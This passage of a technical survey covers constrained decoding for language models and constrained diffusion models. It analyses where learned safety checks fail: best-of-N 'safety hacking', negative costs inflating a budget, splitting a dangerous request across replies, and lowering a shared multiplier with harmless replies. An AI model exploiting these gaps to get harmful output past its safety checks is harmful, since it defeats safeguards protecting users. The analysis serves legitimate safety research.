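InferenceGuard uses a finite penalty and a limited number of samples. If no continuation passes on the second attempt, the search continues with failed ones instead of refusing. If each of the 128 continuations in an attempt independently has a 1% chance of passing, there is a 28% chance that all of them fail, and about an 8% chance that both attempts fail. The theorem doesn't rule this out, and about 9% of Alpaca's replies exceeded the budget.

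The perfect score on Beaver is also limited evidence of safety, because the test set has about 3,400 prompts. Even if the researchers used them all and the prompts were representative, 3,400 safe replies would show with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 0.09%.

The theory also assumes that costs are never negative, so only the effect of γ can raise the budget. But Ji and colleagues report negative average costs. Unless the software treats negative costs as 0 when it updates the budget, a harmless opening with a cost of −20 could raise the budget from 10 to 30. A harmful passage with a cost of 25 would then be within the budget.

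*C-SafeGen* (2026) avoids such offsets by splitting the text into claims and checking each one with a guard model, a classifier for unsafe text. The decoder goes back unless the guard's probability that the claim is safe exceeds its probability that the claim is unsafe by more than a set margin. For example, if the margin is 0.5, the decoder goes back when the probabilities are 0.7 and 0.3, because they differ by only 0.4. A larger margin makes generation slower.

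All these checks depend on a learned model of safety. In Ji and colleagues' tests, the cost model that guided the search also scored the results, so "safe" means safe according to that model. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (2026) uses the term *safety hacking* for cases where a selected reply passes the learned check but breaks the true constraint.

More search can make safety hacking more likely. Suppose 0.5% of the frozen model's replies are harmful, pass the check and have a higher reward than any safe reply. Best-of-N returns such a reply whenever it draws one. The probability of this is 9.5% with 20 samples, 47% with 128 and 92% with 500.

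### Setting a threshold at every token

*Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) presents SITAlign, a decoder that maximises one quality, such as helpfulness, while keeping others above a threshold. The name of the approach, *satisficing*, comes from Herbert Simon's theory that people often settle for "good enough" on some goals.

To choose a threshold, the researchers generated replies with Zephyr-7B-β, a seven-billion-parameter chat model, and scored their harmlessness from −36 to 0. GPT-4 judged more than 90% of the replies that scored −12 or higher to be harmless. A harmlessness threshold of −12 is the same as a cost limit of 12.

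SITAlign then repeats these steps for every token:

1. Sample ten candidates for the next token.
2. Complete the reply from each candidate, score the completions on every quality, and use the scores to estimate how good the finished reply would be.
3. Calculate a multiplier for each threshold.
4. Reweight the candidates with the exponential formula and draw the next token.

The threshold applies to the expected score over the next token, given the text so far. This is stricter than limiting the average score over prompts, because a safe reply to one user cannot offset a harmful reply to another. But a safe possible continuation of the same text can still offset a harmful one. If one candidate token leads to a score of −2 and another to −22, choosing each with probability 1/2 meets a threshold of −12.

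An exact multiplier would take too long to compute at every token, so SITAlign uses a quadratic approximation around a multiplier of 0. The approximation can be far off when the exact multiplier is large. The replies in the three-reply example can serve as candidate tokens, with the distribution without a penalty as the baseline. With a limit of 0.1, the published formula for a single constraint then gives a multiplier of 0.85 instead of 2.81, and the harmful candidate keeps a probability of 44%. The paper bounds the resulting error in the Lagrangian, but that bound does not ensure that the output meets the threshold.

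The experiments covered three tasks, each with a different seven-billion-parameter model:

| Model and dataset | Maximise | Keep above a threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B-β, PKU-SafeRLHF | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
| MPT-7B-Chat, Anthropic-HH | Helpfulness | Humour |
| Minotaur-7B, Summarize-from-Feedback | Summary quality | Faithfulness |

On the first task, SITAlign's win-or-tie rate for helpfulness, as judged by GPT-4, beat that of multi-objective decoding, which maximises a weighted sum of the qualities, by a margin of 22.3%. Multi-objective decoding did better on harmlessness, but SITAlign met its target of a 50% win-or-tie rate for harmlessness against the baseline model. A reply can tie with a harmful one and still be harmful, so this rate is not comparable to InferenceGuard's safety rate.

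### The cost of generating and discarding text

Best-of-20 generates 20 replies for each one it returns. InferenceGuard generates at least 16,384 tokens (4 × 128 × 32) for a 128-token reply, or 128 times as many. The measured time rose less than that, about 33-fold on Beaver and 65-fold on Alpaca with the critic, presumably because the hardware processes many continuations in parallel.

SITAlign may need even more. For a 200-token reply with one completion per candidate, it generates ten completions at each of 200 positions, and each completion averages about 100 tokens. That is about 200,000 tokens in total, or 1,000 for each token in the reply. *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* gives no running times.

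Fine-tuning takes a lot of computing once, while these methods add computing time to every reply. At 70 extra seconds per reply, a million replies would take about 19,400 extra GPU-hours if each one occupied a GPU by itself. Generation-time control therefore makes most sense when replies are few or the limit changes often. A developer can also combine the two approaches, and InferenceGuard was safer and faster on the model that already had safety training.

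### Limits across many conversations

InferenceGuard starts each reply with a new budget. If no reply has a cost above 10, the average cost per reply across conversations also stays at or below 10. But a user can split a dangerous request into five parts and receive five replies with a cost of 9 each. Every reply is within its budget, but the total cost is 45.

Of these methods, the one from Chittepu and colleagues comes closest to a limit across conversations, because it limits the average cost over prompts. Its multiplier stays fixed after calibration, so the decoder will not adjust if users send a higher proportion of malicious prompts than the calibration set contained, and the average cost can then exceed the limit.

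A developer could instead update the multiplier after every reply, as Calvo-Fullana and colleagues do for agents that run indefinitely. The reweighting formula suits this because it gives a policy for any multiplier without further training. With a limit of 0.1 and a step size of 0.1, a harmful reply with a cost of 1 would raise the multiplier by 0.09, and a reply with no cost would lower it by 0.01.

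This would control the long-run average but create a new weakness. After 281 harmless replies in a row, the multiplier would fall from 2.81 to 0, and the next person to send the three-reply prompt would have a 65% chance of getting the harmful reply. A few users who kept provoking harmful replies would also make the model more cautious with everyone else. A separate multiplier for each user would prevent both effects, but anyone could reset theirs by opening a new account.

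## Diffusion models with constraints on what they generate

A diffusion model also generates its output step by step, but each step changes the whole image or robot path instead of adding a token at the end. The model starts from random noise and removes a little of it at each step.

To train a diffusion model, researchers add known amounts of noise to real samples, and a neural network learns to predict the noise. For example, a pixel with brightness x₀ might have a noisy version 0.8x₀ + 0.6ε, where ε is random noise. If the noisy value is 0.7 and the network predicts that ε is 0.5, its estimate of the clean value is (0.7 − 0.6 × 0.5)/0.8 = 0.5. If the next, less noisy version is 0.96x₀ + 0.28ε, then using these estimates, the pixel becomes 0.96 × 0.5 + 0.28 × 0.5 = 0.62. Many samplers also add a little fresh noise at each step, so the same starting noise can lead to different images.

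The clean estimate is an average over everything the noisy sample could become. If a noisy path could pass an obstacle on the left or on the right, the estimate may go through the obstacle. Checking a constraint on early estimates can therefore give the wrong answer.

### Denoising as an MDP

The state is the partly denoised sample, the step number and any prompt. The action is the next, slightly cleaner sample. The network is the policy, and it gives a normal distribution over next samples. The reward comes after the last step, when a scorer rates the finished sample.

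Reinforcement learning can train a diffusion model without the probability of a finished image, which is intractable because it is a sum over every sequence of noisy images that could lead to that image. It uses the probability of a single sequence instead. This is the product of the step probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum over the steps. If a run ends with a high reward, training can make each of its steps more likely.

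The designer fixes the number of denoising steps, so a diffusion model cannot lower its average cost per step by running longer, as a language model can by padding its replies. With 50 steps, the average is always the cost of the finished sample divided by 50. The noisy intermediate images usually harm nobody, so it is more natural to average the cost over finished samples. If the samples are independent, the long-run average cost per sample is the expected cost of one sample, as it is for independent conversations.

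### Constraints on one sample and on the whole output

Suppose a publisher wants at least 40% of its generated portraits to show people over 60. No single portrait can meet or break this requirement, so no limit on single samples can express it. The case for an average constraint is therefore stronger here than for collisions or harmful replies. Whether a robot's path goes through a wall, for example, can be checked from that path alone.

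Suppose 10% of the model's portraits show people over 60. A rule applied to each portrait separately could only require an older person in every portrait or in none. The average constraint instead assigns a cost of 1 to each portrait of a younger person and limits the average cost to 0.6. With β = 1, the reweighting formula for language models meets this limit with a multiplier of ln 6, or about 1.79. Each portrait of a younger person then has a sixth of its former weight, and the share of older people is 0.1/(0.1 + 0.9/6) = 40%. The KL divergence from the original model is 0.31, compared with 2.30 if every portrait had to show an older person.

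One small batch cannot show whether the model meets the requirement. If the true share is exactly 40%, a batch of ten independent portraits has a 38% chance of containing fewer than four older people. With 1,000 portraits, the standard deviation of the measured share is about 1.5 percentage points.

As with harmful replies, the overall share depends on the mix of prompts, so the publisher may need a separate limit, with its own multiplier, for each type of prompt. A prompt that starts with a share of 1% needs a multiplier of 4.19.

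### Updating the multiplier between rounds of training

Khalafi, Ding and Ribeiro (2024), in *Constrained Diffusion Models via Dual Training*, add constraints to the original training of a diffusion model. Each constraint limits the model's denoising loss on an under-represented class. Training alternates between two steps:

1. Train the model on the full dataset, plus λ times the loss on the under-represented class.
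2. Compare the loss on that class with its limit, and update the multiplier λ.

In theory, the result is a model of the original data mixed with extra data from the class. If 10% of the portraits in a dataset show older people, λ = 0.5 raises their share to (0.1 + 0.5)/(1 + 0.5) = 40%. The designer controls this share only indirectly, by setting a limit on the loss. For the same limit, a more varied class gets a larger share, so finding the limit that gives 40% may take trial and error.

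The experiments used handwritten digits, celebrity faces and photographs. Khalafi and colleagues measured quality with the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images. A lower FID is better.

| Dataset | Under-represented classes | FID without constraints | FID with constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Digits 4, 5 and 7 | 15.9 | 13.4 |
| Celeb-A | Men | 19.6 | 11.6 |
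| ImageNet, ten classes | Cassette players, French horns, golf balls | 36.0 | 27.3 |

The constrained models also generated the under-represented classes more often. The limits hold only approximately, because strong duality fails once a neural network represents the model. Training takes the most computation, since the model must be refitted each time λ changes.

#### Fine-tuning an image model under several limits

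Khalafi, Hounie and colleagues (2025), in *Composition and Alignment of Diffusion Models using Constrained Learning*, start from an already trained model instead. They look for the closest model that reaches a required average score on each of several reward models. They measure closeness by summing the weighted squared differences between the two networks' outputs over all denoising steps. After each update of the model, they estimate the average scores and raise the multiplier of every reward whose average is below its required level.

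They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion v1.5, a text-to-image model, with small add-on networks. The rewards were differentiable, so training could pass their gradients back through the denoising steps and did not need the trial-and-error method described above.

In one test, the reward was a learned measure of image preference called MPS. Training on MPS alone tends to give over-saturated, high-contrast images, so the test also used scores that penalise these features. With equal weights on all the scores, the model improved on the penalties while its MPS score fell. With constraints, it came close to the required 50% improvement on every score. In another test with several preference rewards, equal weights made the model overfit one reward and neglect a harder one. The constrained model improved on all of them by the required amount and stayed closer to the original model.

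They also used constraints to combine two models, each with its own prompt, such as "a donut" and "a turtle". They wanted the combination to stay close to both models so that neither object disappeared. Over 50 pairs of prompts, the less well-represented prompt averaged 22.9 on CLIP, a measure of how well an image matches a text. This was slightly above the 22.7 from weighting the models equally.

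These comparisons show that constraints are easier to set than weights, but equal weights are a weak baseline, and a search over weights might have done better. None of the tests limited harmful content. The limits apply to average scores, so a dull image can offset a garish one. Khalafi and colleagues, who presented the work at NeurIPS 2025, name convergence and the amount of data required as open theoretical questions.

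### Matching shares without retraining

Luan, Ng and Ling (2026), in *Inference-Time Attribute Distribution Alignment for Unconditional Diffusion*, leave the model unchanged and steer a whole batch of images together. A classifier estimates the probability that each finished image belongs to each group, and the average of these probabilities gives the batch's shares. The method then repeats three steps:

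1. Denoise the batch with a small adjustment added at every step.
2. Compare the batch's shares with the target, and trace the difference back through the denoising steps.
3. Change the adjustments to reduce the difference, while keeping them small.

This penalizes missing the target rather than imposing a limit, so the shares match the target only approximately. But because the images in a batch are steered together, their shares can be closer to the target than those of independent samples.

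In one test, a face generator had to produce equal numbers of faces in each age, gender or race group, and then balance all three attributes at once. The table gives the *total variation distance*, which is the share of faces that would have to change group to match the target, with the FID in brackets. Particle Guidance is an earlier method that uses the clean estimates to steer generation.

| Target | No steering | Particle Guidance | Luan and colleagues |
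|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.21 (50.7) | 0.15 (114.8) | 0.023 (48.6) |
| Gender | 0.042 (50.7) | 0.043 (78.0) | 0.005 (48.4) |
| Race | 0.56 (50.7) | 0.37 (104.4) | 0.028 (45.6) |
| All three | 0.57 (46.3) | 0.44 (127.0) | 0.11 (41.3) |

The new method matched the targets much better without losing quality. However, the real faces in the FID comparison were mixed in the target proportions, so some of the FID improvement comes from the better mix of faces rather than from better images.

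The method is less accurate with many groups. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs, the distance from equal shares fell from 0.083 to 0.028 with five groups, but only from 0.186 to 0.141 with 100 groups. Luan and colleagues list the extra computation and the need for a fairly large batch as limitations. Each repetition takes a full denoising run and a backward pass through it.

### Updating the multiplier during denoising

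Hadou, Uslu and Ribeiro (2026), in *Constrained Diffusion Models with Primal-Dual Inference*, train one network that takes the multiplier as an input, much as Calvo-Fullana and colleagues do for agents. The network learns to generate samples for many multipliers, so a new limit does not require retraining. Each denoising step then has three parts:

1. Denoise a batch of samples a little, using the current multiplier.
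2. Estimate the clean samples and average their constraint violations over the batch.
3. Use this average to update the multiplier.

Early estimates are poor, but their effect on the multiplier fades as later steps correct it. Hadou and colleagues prove that the multiplier ends up near its correct value. The limits hold approximately and in expectation, and the error depends partly on the quality of the clean estimates and the network.

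The main application is a wireless network whose users interfere with one another. Suppose each of two users can only be on or off, and needs an average rate of 0.6. A user gets a rate of 2 when sending alone, but only 0.3 when both send at once. No single setting meets both users' needs, but taking turns gives each an average rate of 1. A method that corrects every sample separately would exclude this solution. The network uses the samples one after another, so the average over samples is also a long-run average.

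The test had 200 users, each of whom needed an average rate of 0.6.

| Method | Average rate | 5th-percentile rate | Users with enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 2.96 | 0.24 | 85.6% |
| Primal-dual inference | 2.80 | 0.61 | 95.5% |
| Primal-dual Langevin sampling | 2.64 | 0.64 | 96.2% |
| Projection of each sample | 2.59 | 0.51 | 91.9% |
| Imitation of expert solutions | 2.48 | 0.83 | 99.3% |

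Primal-dual inference lowered the average rate by about 5% and left 4.5% of users with unmet requirements. Imitating expert solutions met far more of the requirements, so a designer who cares most about the worst-served users might prefer imitation. Fixing the multiplier at its final or average value increased the total violation, which suggests that changing it during denoising helps.

Hadou and colleagues also tested a model that updates the multiplier only during training. It needed an additional training stage to become competitive, and that stage took more than ten times as many outer training iterations as their own method.

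Sampling takes little extra time, because the clean estimate reuses the network's output. In a test with 500 financial assets and 521 constraints, generating 1,024 portfolios took 37.7 seconds, about the same as without constraints and less than half the 88.3 seconds that projection took. The expected return was 0.154, compared with 0.199 without constraints and 0.126 with projection. Some sector holdings still fell below their minimums, by up to 0.035 on average.

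Neither application involves images or robots. The network learns from known formulas for the objective and constraints. No such formula exists for what makes an image realistic, so the method would need changes to work with a pretrained image model.

### Robot paths that avoid obstacles

Diffusion models can also plan a robot's movements. The model generates a sequence of future positions and speeds, and a second network computes the action that leads from the current state to the next one. The robot takes that action, then plans again.

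A diffusion model trained on safe examples can still generate unsafe plans. *Deep Generative Models with Hard Linear Equality Constraints* (2025) found, in tests on images, that ordinary diffusion models rarely satisfied constraints that their training data followed.

*Constrained Diffusers for Safe Planning and Control* (Zhang, Papachristodoulou and colleagues, 2025) adds constraints to a trained planner in three ways. The projected version moves the plan to the nearest allowed one after every denoising step. The primal-dual version pushes the plan away from violations in proportion to a multiplier that changes at every step. The augmented Lagrangian version adds a quadratic penalty, which reduces violations further.

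For control, each pair of neighbouring states in the plan has to satisfy

h(next state) ≥ (1 − α) · h(current state)

where h is positive in safe states and α is between 0 and 1. If h is the distance to a wall and α = 0.1, a robot 1 metre away may move to 0.9 metres, then to 0.81, and so on. It can approach the wall but never reach it.

The table gives results for Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot with a limit on how fast its thigh joint turns. SafeDiffuser is an earlier method that solves an optimisation problem at every denoising step.

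| Method | Violation in the plan | Violation rate in use | Reward | Seconds per denoising step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 2.55 | 4.82% | 3,592 | 0.0026 |
| SafeDiffuser | 0.00 | – | – | 0.9307 |
| Projected | 0.00 | 0.29% | 3,547 | 0.9305 |
| Primal-dual | 0.10 | 0.41% | 3,551 | 0.0027 |
| Augmented Lagrangian | 0.08 | 0.09% | 3,553 | 0.0031 |

All three versions lowered the reward by only about 1%. Projection made every plan safe but took more than 300 times as long as the primal-dual version. With 20 denoising steps, it took about 19 seconds per plan instead of 0.05. The robot still occasionally broke the limit with projected plans because it did not always follow them exactly.

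In a harder test, a ball ran past a moving obstacle whose future path the planner did not know. The violation rate was 37.7% without constraints, 25.8% with projection, 2.2% with the primal-dual version and 1.6% with the augmented Lagrangian.

The theory behind the two faster versions limits the expected violation, and their convergence guarantees apply only as the number of denoising steps grows without bound. Limiting the expected violation is wrong for a wall, because safe paths can offset a path that hits it. Zhang and colleagues suggest counting only positive violations, as RePO does for language models. When they need a smooth function of the violation g, they use g/(1 + e^(−g)), which is negative for safe paths and so allows some of the offsetting again. For example, a path with g = 0.5 scores 0.31 and two safe paths with g = −1 score −0.27 each, so the average of the three meets a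 limit of zero.

Constraints can also be added during training. In *Aligning Diffusion Model with Problem Constraints for Trajectory Optimization* (2025), adding a penalty for violations raised the training time from 3–8 hours to 14–55 hours. Generating a plan took no longer than before, so the method suits a robot that faces the same kinds of constraint many times.

### Diffusion policies in safe reinforcement learning

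A diffusion model can also choose a robot's actions one at a time, running a short denoising process at every step of the task. The task may continue indefinitely, even though each denoising process ends.

A diffusion policy can favour paths to the left and right of an obstacle while avoiding the path straight into it, whereas a policy that outputs one target plus random noise must give some probability to the middle path if it favours both sides. A diffusion policy can also represent the mix of fast and slow gaits from the earlier example.

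In *How Does the Lagrangian Guide Safe Reinforcement Learning through Diffusion Models?*, Cheng, Yuan and colleagues (2026) train such a policy while the robot explores. Two critics predict the future reward Q and the future cost Q_c of each action. The policy is meant to choose actions by the same exponential formula as for language model replies, with Q and Q_c as the reward and cost. There is no reference model, so β controls how random the policy is. To train the denoiser, the method draws random actions near a noisy one and averages the directions that would improve them, giving more weight to the better actions.

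Using this formula directly made training unstable. The critics are inaccurate at first, which makes λ oscillate, and every change in λ changes the whole distribution of actions. Cheng and colleagues therefore add a quadratic penalty, as in the augmented Lagrangian method, and average several cost critics. They call the result ALGD.

In simulated tasks from Safety Gym and MuJoCo, ALGD achieved competitive rewards and met the cost limit on every task tested. Adding the same kind of penalty to a standard method with a simpler policy did not help consistently, which suggests that the diffusion policy matters too. Most results appear only as curves. Sampling 16 random actions instead of 2 raised the GPU time on one task only from 5.3 to 5.9 milliseconds.

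The limit applies to expected discounted cost, so it can miss harm late in a run, and individual runs can exceed it. The claim that the quadratic penalty leaves the best policy unchanged also has a problem. A one-step task with β = 1 and a limit of 0.5 shows this. A risky action costs 1.5 and earns 0.81 more than a safe action with no cost. With the correct multiplier, which is 1, the policy takes the risky action one time in three, exactly at the limit. With a quadratic penalty of strength 1, the published formula reduces this to 26%. The penalty applies to the cost of each action rather than to the average, so it discourages risky actions that the average limit allows. The policy therefore errs toward caution, but it can lose reward.

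### Discarding samples after generation

The simplest alternative is to generate samples normally and discard those that fail a check. The remaining samples are as good as before, but the method wastes the computation spent on the rest. If a fraction p of samples pass, each accepted sample takes 1/p attempts on average.

In the Stable Diffusion test in *Constrained Diffusion from Binary Evaluations via Learned Doob h-Functions* (2026), 6.1% of the labelled data met the constraint. If a generator had the same rate, filtering by discarding images that fail would take about 16 attempts per accepted image. The paper instead trains a small network on yes-or-no labels to predict the probability that a noisy sample will meet the constraint once finished, and steers denoising to raise that probability. Perfect predictions would give the same distribution as filtering without discarding anything,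 but with a learned network some samples can still fail.

Filtering can also produce a required share. In the portrait example, the publisher could keep every portrait of an older person and one in six of the others. It would keep 25% of all portraits, and 40% of those would show older people. This matches the distribution given by the reweighting formula. It takes four attempts on average for each portrait kept, and only the classifier needs training. Filtering would be a useful baseline for the methods that control shares, but Khalafi, Luan, Hadou and their colleagues do not include it in their main comparisons.

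For robot plans, whether to filter ordinary plans or constrain the planner depends on how often an ordinary plan is safe. In a small maze, SafeDiffuser took about 75 times as long per denoising step as the ordinary planner, so filtering would be faster on average if more than about one ordinary plan in 75 were safe. The primal-dual version took about 6% longer than the ordinary planner, so filtering would be faster only if more than about 94% of ordinary plans were safe. A designer could also use the primal-dual version first, check the finished plan, and run the slower projection only if the check fails.

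Filtering fails when almost no sample meets the constraint. An unconstrained model has essentially no chance of generating several numbers that add up to an exact total, so that constraint has to be built into the sampling, as in *Deep Generative Models with Hard Linear Equality Constraints*. In the two-user wireless example, no single setting meets both requirements, so a filter on single samples would reject all of them.
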